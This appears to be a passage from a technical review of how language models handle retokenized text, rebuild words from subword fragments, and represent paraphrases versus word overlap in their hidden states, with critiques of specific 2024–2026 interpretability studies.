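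*The Token Tax* (2025) compared fragmentation with accuracy across languages, using canonically tokenized text, for ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as fragmentation rose in all 50 regressions, significantly in 24. But languages with little training data tend to be more fragmented, so the models may know them less well. Separating these explanations requires models that differ only in their tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen such models for *TokSuite*, with the same architecture, data and initialization. Running the retokenization test on them would be an obvious next step.

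The test is meaningless for languages that the tokenizer already cuts almost into single characters, as Qwen3's does with Bengali, Gujarati, Tamil and six others. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid tokenizations under Qwen3's vocabulary and more than 10^59 under Gemma's. Many Armenian sentences have exactly one under Qwen3's. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore left these nine languages out of their main analysis. When they tested Gujarati separately with single-character tokens, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 54.3% to 52.8% and Gemma's from 60.8% to 50.3%. Qwen's drop was smaller mostly because retokenization hardly changed its input. A study of outputs should therefore report how far the retokenized input differs from the canonical one in each language.

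### Longer input or unfamiliar input

Retokenized prompts are usually longer, which might be enough to lower accuracy even if the model's grasp of meaning doesn't depend on particular tokens. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated Multi-ARC with tokenizations whose length was within 5% of the canonical one. In the slightly longer group, accuracy barely changed in English (from 88.0% to 87.9%) but fell from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian. They conclude that the gap largely persists. However, the average loss across the 24 languages they list is about 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 for Qwen3-8B under unrestricted random tokenization, so more than half of the loss disappeared.

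That doesn't show that length is the cause, since a tokenization of almost canonical length probably also keeps most of the canonical tokens. Padding the canonical prompt with blanks would better isolate the effect of length. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. With 7,500 blank tokens between the problem and the question, GPT-4o lost 2.1 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test, while Claude 3.5 lost 41.7. Retokenizing a short question adds perhaps a few hundred tokens at most, so length alone is unlikely to explain much.

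Unfamiliarity is a more likely explanation. Steger and colleagues, whose fine-tuning on varied tokenizations almost eliminated the drop on spelling questions, also tried putting ten solved examples before each question, without changing the model's weights. On easy science questions, a uniformly sampled tokenization lowered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 6.8 points when the examples were tokenized canonically, but by only 2.4 points when the examples were retokenized too. Ten examples are unlikely to teach a model how its tokens are spelled. They probably show it what kind of input to expect, and it can already interpret that input.

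Ghosh and Jyothi's own fine-tuning was less successful than their summary suggests. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. In one version the model saw 30 canonical copies of each question, and in another 30 copies with tokenizations of many different lengths. These are the average accuracies across languages:

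| Fine-tuning | Canonical | Random | One token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

Varied training, which they call an effective mitigation, raised accuracy everywhere, including in languages absent from the training data. On retokenized text, it beat training on canonical copies by about a point. But the gap between canonical and random tokenization was 6.5 points before training and 7.0 after, so the model got better at science questions while staying about as sensitive to token boundaries. This doesn't contradict the result from Steger and colleagues, who used about 10,000 training examples and tested on the same kind of task in the same language.

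### Equal answers from different states

Even when retokenization changes no answers, the hidden states will differ. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different token sequences almost surely produce different last-token states in a standard text-generating transformer. The distance between the two states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights give the two sequences different states. Random initialization therefore avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and the researchers show that gradient descent does not lead into it. In billions of comparisons in six real models, they found no two sequences with the same state.

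Since cat + s and ca + ts are different sequences, a model's states cannot be exactly invariant, and researchers can only measure how small the difference is. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. Only the choice made from those probabilities can match exactly. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.9 with canonical tokens, and 0.4 after retokenization, with 0.2 for each of the other three options. It answers B both times, so the test records perfect invariance. Comparing the probabilities would reveal the difference with almost no extra work.

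Outputs can also exaggerate a difference between tokenizations. The base models wrote gibberish in reply to words they could recognise. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) traces such recognition to attention among a word's characters in early layers. Sometimes a model scores poorly because it doesn't follow instructions. Qwen3-4B often failed to reply with a letter as requested and scored 25.9% on a four-option test, but it did better after retokenization.

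Identical text can also have different tokens. *Say Anything but This* (2026) reports more than 11,000 trials in which models had to replace words in a text. Some outputs contained "phantom edits", where the token sequence changed but the string did not. The models had apparently treated two tokenizations of one word as two different words.

Ghosh and Jyothi examined hidden states in one experiment. They took the final-layer state at the last token of a sentence, found the nearest state by cosine similarity among sentences in another language, and counted a success when it belonged to the translation. The other sentences serve as a baseline of unrelated inputs. Retokenization lowered the success rate in all three models, most of all for high-resource European languages. Yet several of those languages had the most stable answers on Multi-ARC in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Their retrieval scores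 also started highest, which left more room to drop, and a last-layer state is specialised for predicting the next token. Still, one would expect this contrast if choosing the right option depends on only part of the hidden state and retokenization mostly disturbs the rest.

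## How models rebuild words from fragments

To answer a question that contains ca + ts, a model has to connect the two fragments with what it learned about "cats". Detokenization is the process by which early layers combine several tokens into a representation of the word they spell. It probably accounts for much of models' robustness to retokenization. Its details matter for the invariance test because a model could pass by turning unfamiliar tokens back into familiar ones.

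### The word appears at its last token

In a model that generates text, the last token of a word is the first position with access to the whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the word there. They took words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole, split each at random into two to five pieces, and applied the logit lens to the state at the last piece. They used the table of input vectors in place of the output matrix because they wanted to know which token the state resembled, not which would come next. For example, when "cats" was split into "ca" and "ts", the lens succeeded if the vector for "cats" was closer to the state than any other in the vocabulary.

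The success rate climbed after layer 4, peaked at over 80% around layer 15 and then declined. The decline is possibly because the state had begun to represent the next token instead. The lens succeeded in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. When typos broke up the words, the success rate peaked at about 40%.

Kaplan and colleagues describe two stages. In the first two or three layers, a word's last piece attends strongly to its earlier pieces, and this attention then drops by up to 90%. The MLP layers then supply the word, and their output often resembles the word a few layers before the hidden state does. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) supports the first stage with evidence from GPT-2's weights alone. It found that the first attention layer favours tokens that are close together and tokens that form words.

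To check that the MLP outputs matter, Kaplan and colleagues took split words such as eat + ing and deleted the outputs that resembled the whole word, about 5% of them. The lens's success rate fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting an equal number of random MLP outputs changed little. Some of that drop is expected, because they used the same lens to choose the deletions and to measure their effect. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, they asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two, and it got 88% right. Random deletions lowered this to 74% and targeted deletions to 41%, so 33 points of the loss are specific to the outputs that carried the country's name.

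### The fragments become hard to read

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied what happens to the fragments themselves. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at a given position, or a token up to three positions earlier. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word such as "northeastern" (n + ort + he + astern), the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers, for the earlier tokens and even for the token at that position. Other positions showed no such drop.

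This is roughly how a state independent of segmentation should look, but "erasure" is too strong a word. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different token sequences almost surely lead to different hidden states, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from those states. The information about the fragments therefore survives, although a linear readout that works at other positions no longer recovers it. A later layer could still use it in another form.

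### Measuring how well a split succeeds

Both 2024 papers describe detokenization on average. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured it for each split separately and then traced it to individual parts of a layer. Their main model was again Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. If $s$ is a split of the word $w$, then its canonicity is

$$\mathrm{canonicity}(s) = \cos\big(h_{30}(s),\, h_{30}(w)\big)$$

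where $h_{30}(s)$ is the state at the last piece after layer 30, and $h_{30}(w)$ is the state at the same depth when the word is a single token. They avoided the very last layer because it reshapes the state for predicting the next token.

Canonicity predicts how often a split word leads to the same next token as the whole word. Busigin and Pinter ranked the two-piece splits of 8,933 English words by canonicity and compared the most probable next token after each split with the one after the whole word. The two matched 78% of the time in the top fifth, where canonicity averaged 0.97, and 24% of the time in the bottom fifth, where it averaged 0.65. The 78% somewhat understates the similarity, because the words were tested without context and several continuations can be nearly tied. After "gender", for example, the most probable next token is a comma, at only 10.8%, so a slight change in the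 state could put another token first.

The place of the cut matters a great deal, even when the number of pieces is the same:

| Split | Canonicity | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| sh + own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| show + n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| med + ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| media + n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |

A linguist would split "shown" into "show" + "n", but the model apparently treats the "n" as the start of another word, such as "nights". An average displacement over random tokenizations, as in the earlier retokenization studies, can therefore combine near-perfect reconstructions with complete failures.

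The patching experiments provide a baseline for the cosines. The state of a badly reconstructed split had an average cosine of about 0.44 with the single-token state of a different word that shares its last piece. The split err + or has a canonicity of 0.48, so its state is hardly closer to "error" than a badly reconstructed split's state typically is to one of these other words. The top fifth's 0.97 is far above the baseline.

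### Turning "error" into "poor"

To find out which parts of the model do the work, Busigin and Pinter paired good splits with bad ones. In one set of 6,409 pairs, the two splits have the same last piece. For example, po + or yields a good reconstruction of "poor" (0.91), while err + or yields a bad one of "error" (0.48). At "or", both runs start from the same row of the lookup table. If the states there come to differ, attention must have brought in the difference from the first piece. The researchers tested this by activation patching:

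1. Run the model on po + or and save the output of layer 1's attention at "or". (Since the count starts at 0, this is the second layer.)
2. Run it on err + or, but replace the attention output at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the state after layer 30 with that of the single token "poor".

Averaged over all the pairs, the bad split's cosine with its partner's word was 0.44 before the patch and 0.69 after it. The good split itself scored 0.91. The patch therefore closed

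$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} \approx 53\%$$

of the gap, more than patching any other single component in any layer. A single vector, transplanted in the second layer, moves the model more than halfway from one word to another.

In another 6,254 pairs, the first piece is the same and the second differs, as in fo + lder (0.94) and fo + od (0.51). Attention's outputs at the last position are nearly the same in both runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, and patching them closes only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of layer 1's MLP closes 53%. Attention thus carries information about the first piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

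The experiment has good controls. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated split, such as ta + ble, closed 8% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter also tried ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is no word to assemble. On a measure that suits both cases, the attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs and 50.8% for split words. The patch also changed the model's output. A bad split's next-token prediction matched the one for its partner's word 3.5% of the time without the patch and 27.6% with it, compared with 60.4% for the good split. Patching in the unrelated split's attention output gave a match rate of 3.9%.

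Three of the layer's attention heads (units that each move information separately) account for most of the effect, but the vectors they write are not yet similar to the input vector of the whole word, with an average cosine of only 0.053. Deleting the output of the MLP in layer 1 lowers canonicity substantially, from 0.95 to 0.78, but most of it remains, so the neighbouring layers must also help rebuild the word.

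Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving the word from a stored lexicon. Busigin and Pinter disagree. They multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4, saw canonicity change smoothly without any threshold, and concluded that the MLP does not look up discrete entries. This experiment doesn't settle the question, because if the MLP did retrieve a stored vector, halving its output would add half of that vector, and canonicity would probably still change smoothly. A better test would be to vary the MLP's input gradually, for instance by blending the attention outputs for "po" and "err".

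The division of labour between attention and MLP appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined, from eight families, but at different depths. In Llama-2-7B, patching the whole state at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words, with the pieces in between passing information along. For two-piece words, models that encode the relative positions of tokens by rotating vectors (RoPE) reached this level in layers 1 to 3, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position reached it in layers 5 to 10. The largest of the twelve models has only 7.1 billion parameters, and all the words were English.

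### Recovering words from single characters

Splitting text into single characters is a harsher test, and many models still answer most questions correctly. Yang, Yang and colleagues studied how in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (March 2026). They used the same lens as Kaplan and colleagues, with the input vectors, but applied it at every character of a benchmark question. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of tokens in the question's canonical tokenization, and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ the set of all tokens that the lens ranks among its top five at any character in layer $\ell$. The recovery score is

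$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

Suppose the canonical tokens of "What is natural gas?" are the four words and the question mark. If the top-five lists at layer 10 contain all of them except "natural", the score at that layer is 80%.

The highest score over all layers ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the tokens, mostly in its early layers. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56% to 71%, about a quarter of the tokens early and the rest much later. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 51% to 55%.

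The score is generous. The example has 20 characters, so the lens produces up to 100 guesses at five tokens. Some targets, such as the question mark, are single characters that were already in the input. A token also counts if it appears at a character of another word. When Yang and colleagues accepted a token only at its own characters, the scores fell slightly and the patterns stayed the same. A useful baseline would be how often the lens finds the tokens of a different question on the same subject.

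The comparison between models is harder to reconcile with this account, because Qwen2.5-7B recovered fewer tokens than Llama-3.2-3B but lost far less accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters, which are the ones likely to carry the content of a question. Either the model represented the longer words in a form that the lens couldn't decode, or it answered without them. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, however, larger models recovered more tokens in early layers and lost less accuracy.

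### Removing the recovered words

To show that models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. For each canonical token $t$, they took its vector $w_t$ from the output matrix and changed the state at each of the token's characters:

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t \rangle\, w_t$$

They did this in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal started in the early layers and hardly at all when it started late. They conclude that the model needs the recovered words to understand the text.

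The procedure detects words with the input vectors but removes them with the output vectors. In Gemma-2-9B these are the same, so it removes the direction that the lens detected. Qwen2.5-7B has separate input and output matrices, so the removed direction can differ from the detected one. This leaves more room for other explanations of the Qwen result and makes it weaker evidence about the recovered words themselves.

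The formula is also a correct projection only if $w_t$ has length 1. With a length of 2, it would subtract four times the component along $w_t$, leaving −3 times the original instead of removing it. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the vectors first.

The starting layer is confounded with the number of layers affected. A removal that begins at layer 5 also covers layer 20 and all later layers, so it should do at least as much damage as one that begins at layer 20, whatever the early layers do. Continuing to the last layer makes sense because a later layer could otherwise write the word again. Because late removal is nearly harmless, the damage must depend on including the earlier layers, but the curves can't show whether removal in those layers alone would be enough to cause it. Removing the words in a short block of layers, and repeating the test with the block at different depths, would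 separate the effect of depth from the effect of the number of layers.

The most important result missing from Yang and colleagues' paper is a control that removes a random direction, or the vector of a word that wasn't in the question, from the same positions and layers. In the experiment with capital cities, random deletions alone lowered accuracy by 14 points. Without a similar figure here, nobody can tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from losing the words and how much from disturbing the model's state in many layers at once.

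Their other intervention is stronger evidence. In the first five layers, they blocked only the attention between characters of the same canonical token, which lowered the recovery scores in every model. In one example, they asked for the capital of France, with the question split into characters, and blocked attention only within "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model kept the information that the question was about a capital but lost which country it was about. This is only one example, but it shows the kind of specific failure that a properly controlled removal experiment would look for. It also agrees with Busigin and Pinter's finding, reached by other means, that models need attention within a word in early layers to put the word together.

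### Passing the test by restoring the token

A model's first few layers could convert fragments such as po + or into exactly the state that the token "poor" would have had, and its other layers could then work as usual. This model would pass a retokenization test on every word in its vocabulary, but everything after the conversion could still be a computation over vocabulary items such as "poor". It would depend on the tokenizer's choice of units as much as before, even though it no longer depended on how the text was split. Passing the test is therefore compatible with the view that language models compute over tokens, as long as those tokens include ones that the model restores itself.

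Canonicity has this ambiguity because it uses the canonical token's own state as the standard. Busigin and Pinter point out that a split might lead to a usable representation of the word in some other form, which their measure would count as a partial failure. The reverse problem matters more for invariance. High canonicity at layer 30 may mean that the fragments returned to the token's representation, or that the fragments and the token both moved to a representation of the word that is specific to neither.

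The lens results don't settle whether detokenization restores tokens or builds words. The state at "ts" comes to resemble the input vector of "cats", which seems to favour restoring tokens, but the lens can only output vocabulary items, so it would output "cats" in either case. The two explanations make different predictions about words with no token of their own, such as "northeastern". If detokenization only restores tokens, the model would have to work with the word's fragments. If it builds words, "northeastern" should get a representation much like that of any other word.

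### Words and phrases without a token

Kaplan and colleagues couldn't use the lens on such words, so they used Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model describe it. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the hidden state in the word's place. When the state came from the last token of a multi-token word at layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the complete word in up to 64% of cases. For 77.4% of the words, the model did so with the state from at least one layer. They concluded that the model has a latent vocabulary, a set of words that it represents as units although the tokenizer doesn't list them.

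To use the latent vocabulary, they turned the state at the last piece of each multi-token word into a new entry for the model's vocabulary. They did this with linear maps and two small matrices, which they trained while the rest of the model stayed frozen. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly with the new entries and 52.2% without them. When they instead built the entries by averaging the vectors of a word's pieces, accuracy was 47.3%, so the model can use the last piece's state as a word better than it can use the average.

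Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, found that models assemble parts of words as well as whole words. For the name "Layla", split into the tokens L + ay + la, they could read "Lay" from the state at "ay" in the first layer and "Layla" from the state at "la" in the fifth. In their study of fourteen languages, including such partial words gave two to three times as many candidates for new vocabulary entries as whole words alone. But their criterion is lenient, because a piece counts if they could read it from any layer.

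At the other end of the scale are names and phrases. Feucht and colleagues used the erasure effect to search for them. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, their score is

$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[\sigma(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + \sigma(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\big]}{2n+1}$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token $i$ places away. The sign $\sigma$ is +1 if that token is inside the sequence and −1 if it is outside. "Calgary" (Cal + g + ary) scores well because the probes can no longer read any of its tokens by layer 9. The fragment g + ary scores worse because the probe at "g" can also no longer read "Cal", which is outside the fragment.

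This search found plausible units, such as "dramatic" and "gold medalists", but it maps the latent vocabulary poorly. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, and the search missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names.

Patchscopes also has weaknesses. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that its descriptions can follow familiar associations instead of the state that was copied in. So a model that receives a trace of "un" and a clear "appiness" might complete "unhappiness" from general knowledge of English, even if the state didn't hold the word as a unit. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that the average Patchscopes score on one model was 0.38 when the runs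 went in parallel and 0.49 when they went one after another, a large difference for a change that should not matter.

Testing this objection requires a control with sequences that aren't words. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, ran one for names. They gave the model a single hidden state from the last token of a name, along with a vector trained to prompt it to write the name out. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. When they replaced the names with random three-token sequences and trained new prompting vectors for them, the best model reproduced 9%.

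So the last state does not simply hold a copy of the preceding tokens. The comparison doesn't rule out guessing, though, because a famous name is easier to guess from partial information than a random sequence. A name's frequency in training text also predicted success better than its number of tokens, which fits both explanations. When Morand and colleagues also gave one of the models the original sentence, its success rate rose from 64% to 93%. Much of the information about a name evidently stays at the earlier positions, where attention can retrieve it, and a test that reads only the last token will miss it.

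The best evidence that models use such units comes from a study of copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) gave models a text that contained a word such as "waxwing" (w + ax + wing) and stopped just before repeating it. They saved one attention head's output at that point and inserted it into a run on a text where the word had not occurred. Some heads made "ax" more likely after "w", so their output already carried information about the second piece before the first was repeated. When random tokens replaced the word, the largest such effect was at most a third as large. These heads attend to the end of a word, where the assembled representation should be. Other heads attend to the next token and copy text piece by piece.

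The two kinds of heads support different abilities. Disabling the heads that copy words made Llama-2-7B worse at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Disabling the heads that copy tokens left it unable to copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. The word-copying heads carry whole multi-token words, so the model does more than restore entries from the tokenizer's vocabulary.

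Detokenization therefore does more than map words back to vocabulary entries, although that may be much of what happens to artificially split words like "poor". Busigin and Pinter had to exclude multi-token words because these have no single-token reference state. One could compare two tokenizations of "northeastern", using different words with the same last piece as the baseline. If the two versions' states converged as closely as those of po + or and "poor", the model would pass the retokenization test on a word that it could not have restored from the vocabulary.

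The whole hidden state is unlikely to converge, because the two routes operate in parallel. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) used the weights of the two kinds of heads to extract different parts of the same hidden states in Llama-2-7B. Analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing were correct 80% of the time in the part that the word-copying heads read, compared with 47% in the unmodified states. The part that the token-copying heads read supported analogies of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

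## Paraphrase tests and the problem of shared words

A state that only listed the letters of a text would pass any retokenization test. It would fail a paraphrase test, because paraphrases change the words as well as the tokens. The simplest paraphrase test checks whether the states of two paraphrases are closer to each other than those of unrelated sentences. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), a study of Serbian text, starts with this check. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) tracks the similarity of paraphrases through the layers. It is low in the early layers, higher in the central ones, and clearly lower again only at the very end. The study interprets this to mean that the early layers process superficially different sentences, which the network then combines into a common meaning.

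### Passing on word overlap alone

Paraphrases usually have many words in common, though, and that may be enough to pass. Consider three captions:

- A woman pushes a pram and waves at a cyclist.
- The woman waves at a cyclist while pushing a pram.
- A woman waves at a pram and pushes a cyclist.

The first two captions mean the same thing and share seven of their ten words. If a state were just the average of the words' input vectors, these two captions would have states close together and far from that of a sentence about stock markets, so averaging would pass the simple test. But the third caption has the same ten words as the first, so their averages would be identical, even though the woman is now pushing the cyclist.

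In practice, just counting shared words gives reasonable estimates of sentence similarity on existing benchmarks, as Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) point out in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*. *PTEB* (2025) uses a language model to paraphrase the test sentences before scoring embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. Its results suggest that some high scores on the original sentences came from token-level shortcuts that paraphrasing removed.

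Serbian speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, which makes it possible to compare two versions of a sentence without shared tokens. *One Language, Two Scripts* describes hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each state into a small number of active features. For the same sentence in the two scripts, about 58% of the features active in either version were active in both, compared with about 28% for unrelated sentences. Shared tokens can't explain this overlap, but the two versions still contain the same words, so it may show only that the model recognises both spellings of a word early on.

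In an older study, *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022) measured how much such surface features contribute in the six encoder layers of an English–German translation model. They rewrote active sentences in the passive, changing "She took the book" to "The book was taken by her", for example, and kept 1,169 pairs after checking them by hand. For each of the 1,024 coordinates of a layer's output, they averaged the values over the words of each sentence, then measured how strongly the averages for the active sentences correlated with those for their passive counterparts.

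Many coordinates correlated strongly between sentences and their passive versions, but so did some in two control experiments. In one, the researchers replaced the words with random tokens but kept each sentence's length. The model adds a fixed vector for each position to its input, and the average of these vectors depends only on sentence length. The passive versions were only about two tokens longer, so their averages were nearly the same. In the other, the researchers kept the tokens and removed the position vectors, which reproduced most of the remaining pattern. When two sentences shared neither words nor positions, the correlations stayed between −0.27 and 0.31. The researchers concluded that word choice and sentence length account for most of the similarity between paraphrases.

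That conclusion applies to single coordinates of a small translation model, and meaning could be spread over many coordinates. Models that use RoPE also don't add position vectors to the state, so length would have to affect it in some other way. But the basic experiment needs few resources, so more recent studies could easily include it.

Patel and colleagues also found that the model uses the difference between paraphrases. When they shifted the states of passive sentences by the difference between the average active and the average passive state, the German translations moved towards the active voice. Random shifts worked much worse. A translator has to know which form the original took, so a state that was completely invariant to paraphrase would be less useful for translation.

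### Making shared words count against the model

In a triplet test, word overlap favours the wrong answer, because the distractor shares the anchor's words while the paraphrase uses others. The most thorough study of this kind is *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* by Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, from June 2026. They scale every state to length 1 and take the distance $d_\ell$ between two states at layer $\ell$. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of triplets with anchor $a$, paraphrase $p$ and distractor $q$, the success rate is

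$$\mathrm{SR}_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(a,p,q)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\, d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{d_\ell(a,q),\, d_\ell(p,q)\} \,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest pair and 0 otherwise. One of their triplets has the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle" and the distractor "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building". The distances below are invented for illustration.

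| Pair | Layer 8 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor and paraphrase | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anchor and distractor | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Paraphrase and distractor | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Result | failure | success |

Suppose that at layer 8 the anchor has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the paraphrase and 0.80 with an unrelated caption, which is a distance of 0.63 for the unrelated caption. Layer 8 passes the simple test because the paraphrase is closer to the anchor than the unrelated caption is. It fails the triplet test because the word "outside" barely changed the state.

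The success rate needs no correction for the narrow cone that all states occupy, because it only compares distances within one layer. Random distances would give a success rate of one third, while states that only listed words would give a rate near zero. A rate well below a third is therefore evidence that shared words bring states closer together, but a rate near a third could also mean that the layer doesn't systematically distinguish these sentences. Rizwan and colleagues count every failure as lexical influence. They could separate the two cases by reporting how often the anchor and the distractor were the closest pair.

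### Two datasets of different difficulty

Rizwan and colleagues tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, as well as two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. They took triplets from two datasets.

CounterFact consists of unfinished statements of fact. One triplet has the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". The researchers used the five available distractors whose wording was most similar to the anchor's, which produced 125,000 triplets from 5,000 facts.

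SugarCrepe++ is a dataset of image captions built by Dumpala and colleagues. The study used only the text. The distractors swap two objects or attributes within a caption, or replace an object, attribute or relation. Dumpala and colleagues had already run the same triplet test on the final vectors of older text-only embedding models. They also asked graduate students to pick which of the three captions had a different meaning. The table shows success rates in per cent.

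| Change in the distractor | BGE-small | Sentence-T5-xl | Angle-Llama-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped objects (holds a spoon, holds a cupcake) | 15.5 | 47.4 | 38.0 | 96.7 |
| Swapped attributes (brown water, brown hydrant) | 24.0 | 49.3 | 45.8 | 93.3 |
| Replaced object (wall, ceiling) | 94.2 | 91.0 | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| Replaced attribute (open, closed) | 75.0 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 98.3 |
| Replaced relation (inside, outside) | 75.5 | 75.3 | 81.4 | 96.7 |

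BGE-small scores 15.5% on swapped objects, less than half of what random distances would achieve, so its vectors there reflect the shared words. The larger models do better but still fail more than half the time on both kinds of swap. All three models nearly match people when a new object appears in the caption, so an average over the five types would hide most of the problem.

The newer embedding models that Rizwan and colleagues tested show the same contrast. They were almost perfect on CounterFact, but on SugarCrepe++ they did best when the main object changed and struggled when only attributes or relations changed. Training a model specifically to judge similarity of meaning therefore doesn't remove the influence of shared words.

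The near-perfect scores on CounterFact are weaker evidence than they look. In the example, the anchor shares three of its five words with the paraphrase ("Justin Fleming was") and only two with the distractor ("originally from"). A state that recorded only the words, or only the person's name, would get this item right. Ranking distractors by word overlap doesn't prevent this, because the paraphrase can share even more words with the anchor. Overlap scores for both pairs in every triplet would show how many items have a distractor that shares more words with the anchor than the paraphrase does.

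### Averaged states, last tokens and depth

For the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, states averaged over all tokens generally did better than the state at the last token, more clearly so on CounterFact. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that a single position summarises the sentence poorly, but the wording of the prompts could also explain the gap. In the Justin Fleming example, the anchor and the distractor both end in "from" while the paraphrase ends in "to", so the last-token states of the wrong pair start from the same row of the lookup table. A place name should also come next in all three prompts. In four of the five caption examples printed in the study, all three versions end in a full stop, so neither pair has this advantage. That may be why the gap was smaller for captions.

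Failures occurred at every depth. With averaged states, the success rate often fell for a few layers in the middle of the model and then recovered, while with last-token states it stayed flat or rose slowly over the same range. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even they often failed on SugarCrepe++. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a model had similar success rates up to about mid-depth, after which the instruction-tuned version's rate rose faster. Changing the instruction before the text hardly affected the success rates across layers for averaged states.

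Later layers do better on these tests, but shared words still affect the representations in the last layer. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that depth helps when paraphrases are compared with scrambled sentences across models. The influence of shared words affects tools that rely on hidden states, such as BERTScore, which rates a summary by comparing the states of its tokens with those of another text. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that reused the words of a news article to say something unrelated to it. BERTScore rated these texts at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases.

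### When probes can no longer read the token

If a layer represented meaning rather than words, one might expect the original tokens to be harder to recover from it. Rizwan and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe at each layer on Wikipedia text while keeping the model frozen. The probe maps the state $h$ at a position to $z = Wh + b$ and picks the vocabulary item whose input vector has the highest cosine similarity to $z$.

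The probes identified tokens very accurately in the earliest layers. Accuracy was lowest around the middle of the model, partly recovered in later layers, and dropped again near the end. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a related property, a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes for base form started at 80–100% accuracy and declined with depth, whereas probes for grammatical form, such as the past tense, stayed near 90–100% throughout.

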